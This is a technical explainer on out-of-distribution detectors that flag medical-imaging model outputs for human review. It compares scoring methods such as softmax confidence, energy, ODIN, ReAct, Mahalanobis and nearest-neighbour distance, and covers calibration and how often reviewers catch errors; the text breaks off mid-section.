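# Out-of-distribution detectors as alarms for human review of AI outputs

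## What a review alarm does and how its success is counted

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and gives each input a number, called the detector score. The score should be higher for inputs that are less like the data the model learned from. Some organisations use it as an alarm, sending a case to a person when the score passes a threshold. They hope that the model makes most of its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so that a person who checks those inputs will catch most of the mistakes. This works only if the detector picks out the right cases and the people who review them make better decisions than the model did.

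The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the reject option, which weighed the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a refusal. For neural networks, the usual starting point is the simple method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which uses the probability a network gives to its top answer as the score. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related to out-of-distribution detection. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), these fields developed separately but have so much in common that writers use their names interchangeably.

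### One X-ray, from model to decision

For example, a hospital might use an AI model to read chest X-rays. The hospital's software passes each X-ray to the model, which returns a probability for each of a dozen or so findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for the same X-ray, and the software compares that score with a preset threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the model's output passes through without review. If it is above, the software flags the X-ray and adds it to a radiologist's queue, with or without the model's reading attached. The radiologist agrees with the model or overrules it, and that final decision goes into the patient's record.

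Now suppose the picture shows a knee. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) explains that this could happen because staff do part of the filing by hand and can swap the labels when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. A chest model has no output for "this is a knee", but it can still assign a high probability to lung disease. In a service that moves urgent-looking pictures to the front, this confident error delays patients who really have a collapsed lung. Wollek and colleagues fed X-rays of other body parts to a widely used chest classifier, and without a detector it discarded none of them.

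Any radiologist would spot the knee at once, so here a flag is all it takes. Most unfamiliar inputs are less obliging.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The training distribution is the population from which the model's training data came. For a model that reads chest X-rays, that might be frontal X-rays of adults from a handful of hospitals, taken on particular machines, with a particular mix of diseases. An input from that population is in-distribution, or familiar. Experimenters can observe only samples of the distribution, so they have to decide what counts as familiar. They usually treat a held-out part of the training dataset as familiar and some other collection of images as OOD.

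Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted out-of-distribution (OOD) medical images into three types: images unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest model; images taken incorrectly, such as a chest X-ray from the side when the model learned from frontal views; and correctly taken images that show a disease missing from the training data. The wrist X-ray is far OOD, meaning it is plainly different from the training data, while a frontal chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease is near OOD because it looks much like the training images. This distance greatly affects detection. When Cao and colleagues held four chest conditions out of training, none of the methods they tried recognised them significantly better than chance.

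Other writers draw the line between near and far OOD slightly differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines near OOD as a class left out of training but taken from the same dataset, and far OOD as images from another dataset. Near OOD cases can be common. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) mentions a dermatology study in which hundreds of rare skin conditions, each too infrequent for its own class, together made up about 20% of the cases.

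When an image shows a knee or a disease absent from the training data, the right answer is a new class that is not on the model's list. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the list of answers still fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a camera system trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In symbols, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. A new X-ray machine at the hospital is another example, because it changes the contrast of the pictures but not what counts as pneumonia.

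Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) treats shifted images as familiar because the classifier should be able to handle them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that designers build networks to keep their predictions the same under small shifts, which makes those predictions poor evidence that a shift has occurred. By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that shifts range from harmless blemishes to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a model should not answer in the latter case. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) puts shifted images in their own category, between familiar and near OOD. For a review alarm, it is more useful to know whether the model still gets the shifted images right, which no definition can establish.

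### Two measures of a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less useful to anyone running one, who has to choose a threshold.

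FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass without a flag when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. A lower value is better. Some papers instead define it as the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor FPR95, and so make more errors than most people would expect from the AUROC alone. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), the best of three results on one set of unfamiliar cancer slides had an average AUROC of 93.65% and an average FPR95 of 37.72%. Under the first definition of FPR95, the detector would miss more than a third of the unfamiliar slides; under the second, a pathologist would have to look at more than a third of the familiar ones.

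An AUROC also means little unless you know which two groups it compares. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as separate problems and computed an AUROC for each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the two results happened to be close, at 93% for telling wrong answers from right ones and 96% for telling OOD images from familiar ones.

### Novel and wrong are different things

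Put the two distinctions together, familiar against novel and right against wrong, and every case falls into one of four boxes.

| Case | Chest X-ray example | Would a perfect novelty detector flag it? | Does it need a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | Ordinary image, pneumonia correctly reported | No | No |
| Familiar and wrong | Ordinary image, faint nodule missed | No | Yes |
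| Novel and right | Image from a new machine, correctly reported | Yes | No |
| Novel and wrong | Knee reported as lung disease | Yes | Yes |

The detector is meant to flag cases in the bottom two rows, but a reviewer is needed for those in the second and fourth. A flag on a case in the third row therefore counts as a success in novelty detection but is a false alarm for the radiologist who spends time reviewing it.

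Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much detecting novel images differs from catching a classifier's errors. They knew which images in their test sets were novel, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every novel image and nothing else, and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. They did this for 27 pairings of familiar and OOD data, with two networks each. When the novel images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the tests, because the classifier had also misclassified familiar images. It did worse under covariate shift, where it also rejected many correct answers. For example, doubling the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the brightened images count as OOD, a detector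 that flags them all sends about four correct answers to review for each wrong one.

The 7% probably makes novelty detection look better than it would be in a hospital, because the result depends on how many of the images are novel. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a model gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every image of a new class wrong. On a test set of 10,000 images, half of them novel, it makes 5,250 errors, 5,000 of them on novel images, and the perfect detector flags 95% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred is novel, the model makes 595 errors, 100 of them on novel images, and the same detector flags 17%.

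In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from two of the systems, so the images contain plenty of traces that a detector could pick up. Yet their pneumonia models did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons. The other two comparisons both used data from Indiana, which had just 39 pneumonia images, too few to rule out a real drop. Many of the outside X-rays were therefore probably "novel and right", but the study doesn't establish how many. By contrast, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

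Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models in directions that the final layer ignores. The models' outputs stayed the same to many decimal places, but a monitor on the features raised the alarm all six times. Under ordinary image changes such as blur and noise, the feature monitor fired in 97% of conditions and a monitor on the outputs in 52%. These monitors compare batches of 200 images, whereas a review alarm judges one at a time, but in both cases a detected change does not necessarily mean that the answer got worse.

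Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade such monitors on the errors they catch, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats their verdict that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for errors. Detecting novelty still has some merit. With new classes, the third row of the table is empty because a model cannot name a disease it has no output for, so every correct flag is also a correct call for review. Cao and colleagues also argue that a diagnostic system should withhold its answer on any case outside the population it was validated on. On that view, a right answer to a novel case is luck, so checking it is not wasted effort.

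How to score an alarm on a familiar input that the model gets wrong depends on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or to catch errors. Guha Roy and Ren give their skin model a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for abstaining on any familiar condition. Abstaining when the model would have been wrong therefore halves the penalty but still counts as a mistake. Someone who only wanted to catch errors would not penalize it.

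### The catch rate

A flag corrects nothing until a person acts on it. The catch rate, the share of the model's errors that people correct before they take effect, covers both steps:

catch rate = f × h1 + (1 − f) × h2

Here f is the share of errors that the detector flags, h1 is the share of flagged errors that people correct, and h2 is the share of unflagged errors that people correct anyway. We should not expect h1 to be 1. Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, cite reports that physicians miss findings in about 30% of abnormal chest X-rays. Reading X-rays is not quite the same task as correcting a model, but the figure gives a rough idea of how high h1 can be. The formula leaves out right answers that reviewers overturn by mistake, so a full account has to count those separately.

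The value of h2 depends on who looks at the unflagged cases. Under deferral, also called selective prediction, the model decides those cases alone, so h2 = 0 and the catch rate is f × h1. In the invented example, f is 17%, so reviewers who correct 70% of the errors they see would catch about 12% of all errors, and even flawless reviewers would catch only 17%.

Radiologists are now debating a version of this in which the model's own verdict of "abnormal" serves as the flag. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss letting software report normal chest X-rays with no human reader. British rules forbid this because a human operator must sign off each report, although one product, from the company Oxipit, has a European CE mark for it. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives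 some idea of what such software would miss. The team ran a commercial model over 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning that its output did not affect care. The model called 12,422 normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among them. Storey and colleagues put the miss rate at 0.05% of all the X-rays, but it is about one in 400 of the images that a radiologist might no longer read. Most of the misses were subtle or overlapping lesions. These sound like familiar cases that the model gets wrong, which a novelty detector has no particular reason to flag.

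Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the images the software calls normal. If they read one in twenty before the report goes out, h2 rises from zero to at most 0.05. The sample is useful mainly because it shows how many errors the alarm misses, which the flagged cases cannot show.

In assisted reading, by contrast, a person reads everything and the flag only marks some cases for closer attention, so h2 is well above zero. Rearranged, the formula is h2 + f × (h1 − h2). If people correct flagged and unflagged errors equally often, f drops out and even a perfect detector changes nothing. The alarm can also do harm through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning, without enough checking. Readers may relax when no flag appears, and h2 then falls below the rate they managed without an alarm. Suppose readers correct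 70% of the model's errors without an alarm, and with one they correct 90% of the flagged errors and 60% of the rest. The alarm then has to flag more than a third of all errors to raise the catch rate. The detector in the invented example, though perfect at spotting novelty, would lower it to 65%.

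## Choosing a score: softmax confidence and energy

The detector affects the catch rate through f, the share of errors it flags, which depends first on how it scores each input. The scores that take the least computation need only the numbers a classifier produces in its last step. An organisation that runs its own model already has these numbers for every case, so it can build an alarm from them without retraining the model or keeping the training data.

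### Logits, softmax and confidence

Suppose a chest model has to choose one of three answers: normal, pneumonia, or fluid around the lung. Its final layer computes one number for each answer. These numbers are the logits, and they can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Here f_i is the logit of answer i. If the logits are (5, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the first answer gets a probability of 148.4 / 152.1, or 0.976. This largest probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which people usually call the classifier's confidence. One minus the MSP is a detector score that rises as the model becomes less confident.

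Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016 whether softmax confidence falls when a model is wrong or when its input is unfamiliar. They used classifiers for images, film reviews, news topics, parts of speech and recorded speech. The AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones ranged from 82% on film reviews to 97% on handwritten digits. The AUROC for spotting unfamiliar inputs was 96% when a digit classifier received handwritten letters and 75% when a topic classifier received discussion topics left out of its training. It was 61% when a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* received text from blogs.

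Their digit classifier also gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. One reason is that softmax exponentiates the logits, so an answer whose logit is 4 higher becomes 55 times as probable. Most real digits scored even higher than the noise, so the AUROC for separating the two was still 90%. A rule such as "review anything below 80%" would probably have let most of the noise through, while a threshold based on the scores of real digits would have caught much of it. Salehi and colleagues credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and in 2021 they still considered its baseline hard to beat.

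### Energy

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

T is the temperature, a constant normally set to 1. The sum is mostly the exponential of the largest logit, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. Higher energy means a more unusual input.

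| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | −10.02 |
| (10, 9.9, 0) | 0.525 | −10.64 |

The first two rows have the same gaps and so the same confidence, but energy ranks the first as more unusual. This could be useful because a logit is a weighted sum of features the network found in the image. A familiar image tends to have many features that point to its class, while an unfamiliar one may match every class weakly but still match one better than the rest.

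*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) gives a real pair of images for which this happens. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on one of its own test images and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The paper also shows that the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two terms partly cancel.

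With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence missed an average of 51.0% of unfamiliar images across six test sets, and energy missed 33.0%. Energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and had a lower AUROC than softmax on two of the six sets. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, energy reduced the miss rate from 80.4% to 73.6%, so most unfamiliar images still passed.

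Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with how likely an input is under the training distribution, because training lowers the energy of the correct answer. But ordinary training doesn't directly reward low energy on familiar inputs. It rewards a high probability for the correct answer, and that probability stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount. Networks often give familiar inputs low energy anyway, but anyone building an alarm has to check this for their own model.

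The third row of the table matters more for an alarm meant to catch errors. Two answers have similar probabilities, and softmax confidence drops to 0.525, but the energy score ranks this case as the most familiar of the three. Energy can therefore miss ambiguous but familiar cases, where many errors occur. Liu and colleagues compared the scores on detecting unfamiliar images, so the gains they found for energy do not show that it catches more wrong answers.

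Energy also requires the logits. A hospital whose supplier provides only probabilities cannot compute it, because the first two rows of the table have the same probabilities but different energies.

### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large class of neural network classifiers, confidence rises as inputs get farther from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or a close variant.

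The proof starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f_k(x) = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, logit k equals α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, and the gap between the largest logit and any other grows linearly with α. The MSP equals 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum is over the other classes, so it approaches 1.

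With two classes and a gap of 0.1α, for example, confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights v_k within a region and inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues consider the first condition very mild. Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Energy also fails whenever the largest logit rises along the line, because the energy then falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar.

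Real images do not satisfy the second condition, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply directly to images, but they tested the idea on them. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, more than 98% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore get very high confidence, although these ones were constructed for the test.

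These results don't prove that a chest model will give a knee X-ray high confidence. Confidence did fall on ordinary unfamiliar photographs in the same study. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. But the scores overlapped, so a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images also passed 78% of the house numbers.

Results with other activation functions also suggest that ReLU is not the main cause of such everyday failures. *DAVIS* (2026) compares softmax scores under four of them, including tanh, whose output cannot exceed 1. On the harder of two benchmarks, the FPR95 was between 79.9% and 81.6% for all four. A simpler explanation is that training teaches a classifier to tell its own classes apart but does not teach it to be less confident on other inputs.

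Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on images close to that noise. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80% to 26%, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's, stayed at 76%.

### Temperature scaling, ODIN and ReAct

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer is most probable. If there are only two classes, it also doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence, so an alarm that sends the least confident 5% to reviewers sends the same cases as it would without scaling.

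With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, an input with logits (3, 0, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.870 at T = 1 and 0.310 at T = 10, while one with logits (10, 8.2, 0, 0) has 0.858 and 0.389. This happens because confidence at a low temperature depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits, but the gaps between the largest logit and all the others matter as the temperature rises.

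*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which combines a high temperature, up to 1,000, with a small change to the image. ODIN calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's confidence in its current answer, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and scores the altered image. The shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. For one CIFAR-10 network and one set of unfamiliar images, ODIN reduced the share missed from 34.7% to 4.3%.

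ODIN takes much more computation than softmax or energy because it needs a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass for every image. It also has two settings, which Liang and colleagues tuned using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset they tested on, although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. A hospital does not have a sample of the unfamiliar images it will receive in the future. When Liu and colleagues ran ODIN on their own CIFAR-10 network, it missed 35.7% of unfamiliar images on average, slightly more than energy at T = 1, which needs no tuning. Raising the temperature made energy perform worse.

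Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images produced unusually large activations in a few units of a network's second-to-last layer, from which the network computes the logits. These large values can raise a logit and with it the confidence. ReAct caps every activation in that layer at a fixed limit, typically the level that 90% of activations on familiar data stay below, and then computes the logits as usual.

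The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The cap reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed from 58.4% to 31.4% with energy as the score, and from 67.0% to 58.3% with softmax. It also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the capped values for the alarm and the original ones for the answer. This adds very little computation because only the last layer has to run again.

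The limit matters. Capping activations at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th raised the miss rate with energy to 74.6%, worse than with no cap. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of pure noise, which are easy to obtain. ReAct also helps less with functions such as tanh, which prevent large activations. On the harder benchmark in *DAVIS*, it lowered energy's FPR95 by 11 points with ReLU and by 4 with tanh.

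### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Engineers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To reduce it, they often use temperature scaling, which means choosing the temperature T that makes the probabilities best fit held-out familiar examples.

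An alarm needs errors to score as more unusual than correct answers, and calibration does not ensure this. A model that gives every image 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Conversely, squaring every confidence value would ruin the calibration but would not change the ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same. Calibration still helps whoever sets the threshold estimate how many unflagged answers will be wrong.

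That estimate holds only for the population on which the engineers fitted it. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the familiar images to which it gives 90% confidence. If knee images come to make up a tenth of the images given that confidence, and the model is wrong about all of them, its accuracy on images given 90% confidence drops to 81%.

Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident depends on the model. Earlier research mostly found networks to be overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer vision models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

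As images became more corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence. For the newer models, this offset some of their initial underconfidence and improved their calibration. But temperature scaling fitted on clean images had already removed that underconfidence, so on the most heavily corrupted images it increased EVA's calibration error by 0.034 compared with no scaling.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a partial remedy. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and tested them on shifts such as a change of scanner or patient population. Single models were best calibrated under shift when the researchers added unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out examples, about one for every ten familiar images. This often made calibration worse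 on familiar data, so an organisation has to decide whether calibration matters more on familiar or shifted data.

Both studies found that large-scale pretraining tends to help under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that models built on foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Hekler and colleagues add a caution for hospitals that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four biomedical datasets, regardless of model generation.

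### Large pretrained vision models

The older scores still serve as baselines. *TriScore* (2026) compares a new detector with fifteen others, including softmax, energy, ODIN and ReAct, on two convolutional networks and two transformers. The proof by Hein and colleagues does not apply to standard vision transformers, whose attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. It therefore does not guarantee that these models fail on inputs far from the training data, but their outputs on nearer inputs may still be unreliable.

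No output-based score is best for every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares softmax confidence, energy and the largest logit (MaxLogit). Softmax had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3, and MaxLogit on a Swin Transformer. A high second-largest logit lowers softmax confidence, shifts the energy score slightly toward in-distribution, and doesn't affect MaxLogit, so the best score depends on how a network spreads its logits.

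Methods that alter activations can also fail when the architecture changes. According to *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), two successors to ReAct, ASH and SCALE, fail on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer because the relevant layer in those networks contains negative values.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, needs its own version of these scores. It rates the similarity between an image and each class name from −1 to 1. The usual detector, maximum concept matching, applies a softmax to those similarities and takes the largest value. *ΔEnergy* (2025) restates a proof that, under certain assumptions, the softmax step reduces the share of unfamiliar images missed. The case for energy is the opposite, that softmax discards useful information about the overall level of a model's outputs. The results probably differ because CLIP's similarities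 have a fixed range, so their overall level contains less information to lose.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 90.8% for this CLIP detector on ImageNet. But CLIP classified only 67.0% of the in-distribution images correctly, so even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would leave about a third of them misclassified and unflagged.

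Pretrained models are also difficult to test because nobody can be sure which inputs are new to them. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, includes ImageNet pictures among its most unfamiliar inputs, but models pretrained on ImageNet have already seen similar ones. The paper attributes part of the improvement from pretraining to this overlap. Even with that improvement, it describes the error rates of the detectors tested on ConvNeXt and vision transformers as too high for practical use.

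Strong internal features do not guarantee informative outputs either. In the mixture-of-experts study, a classifier built on DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without labels, correctly classified 86.0% of ImageNet images, far more than CLIP. Its MaxLogit score had an average AUROC of only 84.7%, whereas a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training images reached 92.2% on the same network.

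## Choosing a score: feature distance and disagreement between models

A classifier computes its logits from the output of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers called features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for each image, and a chest model with three answers would reduce them to three logits. Two images with very different features can therefore have the same logits. Feature-distance scores avoid this loss by comparing an image's features with those of the training images. Another approach is to run several models on the same image and measure how much their answers differ.

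### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known feature distance comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Setting it up takes one pass over the training images. For each class c, engineers average the features of its images to get the class mean μ_c. They then measure how the features vary around these means and pool the result over all classes into one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. For a new image with features z, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

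M(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the squared distance. Its square root is a distance in standard deviations, and it ranks the images in the same order.

Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently, and one class with mean (0, 0). The features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean, which is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations. The point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units from the mean, but that is 1.5/0.5 = 3 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis score ranks (0, 1.5) as more unusual because familiar images rarely fall that far from the mean in the second feature.

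The score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions would produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, but other distributions can too, so this doesn't prove that real features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's softmax prediction.

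Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and set the threshold to let 95% of it pass. The plain distance missed 45.5% of house-number photographs, compared with 67.5% for softmax confidence and 13.5% for ODIN. They cut the miss rate to 3.6% by changing the pixels slightly, much as ODIN does, and by combining distances from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples. Most later work uses only the second-to-last layer, so results published under the name "Mahalanobis" can come from quite different detectors.

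An input with a small distance can still be hard to classify. If we add a second class to the example, with mean (2, 0) and the same variances, the point (1, 0) is only half a standard deviation from either mean. It looks very familiar, yet the two classes are equally likely. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) ignored the class labels and measured the distance to a single Gaussian, which detected unfamiliar images almost as well as the original score. They concluded that the score does not depend on how confident the classifier is. It can therefore detect unfamiliar images that softmax confidence misses, but it is probably a poor guide to errors on familiar ones.

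### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, including directions unrelated to the classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images were farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images only in the 120 directions where features varied most. In the remaining directions, the two sets were about equally far from the means, and these distances added enough to the total score to hide much of the difference.

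The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class. In the two-class example, if the classes are the same size, this Gaussian has mean (1, 0) and variances 5 and 0.25.

| Features | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
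| (1, 0), halfway between classes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 9.2 | −0.2 |

The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it cancels out of the relative score. This removes noise if the feature is irrelevant, but it also means that (0, 1.5) gets the same score as the class mean, despite being three standard deviations from the nearest class. The ambiguous point now has the highest score. In this respect the relative score behaves more like softmax confidence, which may be why the two often give similar results.

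On networks trained from scratch, the relative score raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a DNA-sequence benchmark. Softmax confidence reached 80.1% and 66.5% on the same tests. For a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the original distance did slightly better (94.4%) than the relative score (93.1%). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features.

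The DNA experiment also shows that further training can make a detector worse. As training continued, the classifier's accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the original distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model's alarm therefore needs retesting after every update, even one that improves accuracy.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

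The features of a single class may form several clusters. Suppose half of a hospital's pneumonia images come from one machine and half from another, and their features form two tight clusters around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The class mean is (0, 0), where there are no training images, but an unfamiliar image that lands there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score measures the distance to actual training examples, so it would put that image about 3 units away. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) compute the distance from the new image's features to those of every training image and take the k-th smallest. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. A larger k protects against stray training examples. If one knee X-ray has slipped into the chest training data, a new knee X-ray will be close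 to that one but still far from its 50th-nearest neighbour.

The method assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, which is an advantage because, in a statistical test, the features of each class in the network differed significantly from a Gaussian distribution. It depends on normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). In the networks tested, familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so without normalisation familiar images could be far apart simply because their vectors were long. Normalising reduced the FPR95 by 61 percentage points in a test on ImageNet.

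On a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, kNN missed an average of 54.7% of unfamiliar images, compared with 58.4% for energy, 67.0% for softmax confidence and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. kNN missed far fewer close-up photographs of textures than energy did (10.9% against 53.7%) but more photographs of places (78.2% against 64.9%). Contrastive training, which draws the features of images in the same class together, reduced kNN's average miss rate to 38.5%. However, it requires retraining the network, which a hospital with a purchased model cannot do.

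### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Normalisation also helps the Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) asked why the distance works well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the distance missed 31.3% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO test set on one vision transformer and 58.2% on another kind of transformer, SwinV2.

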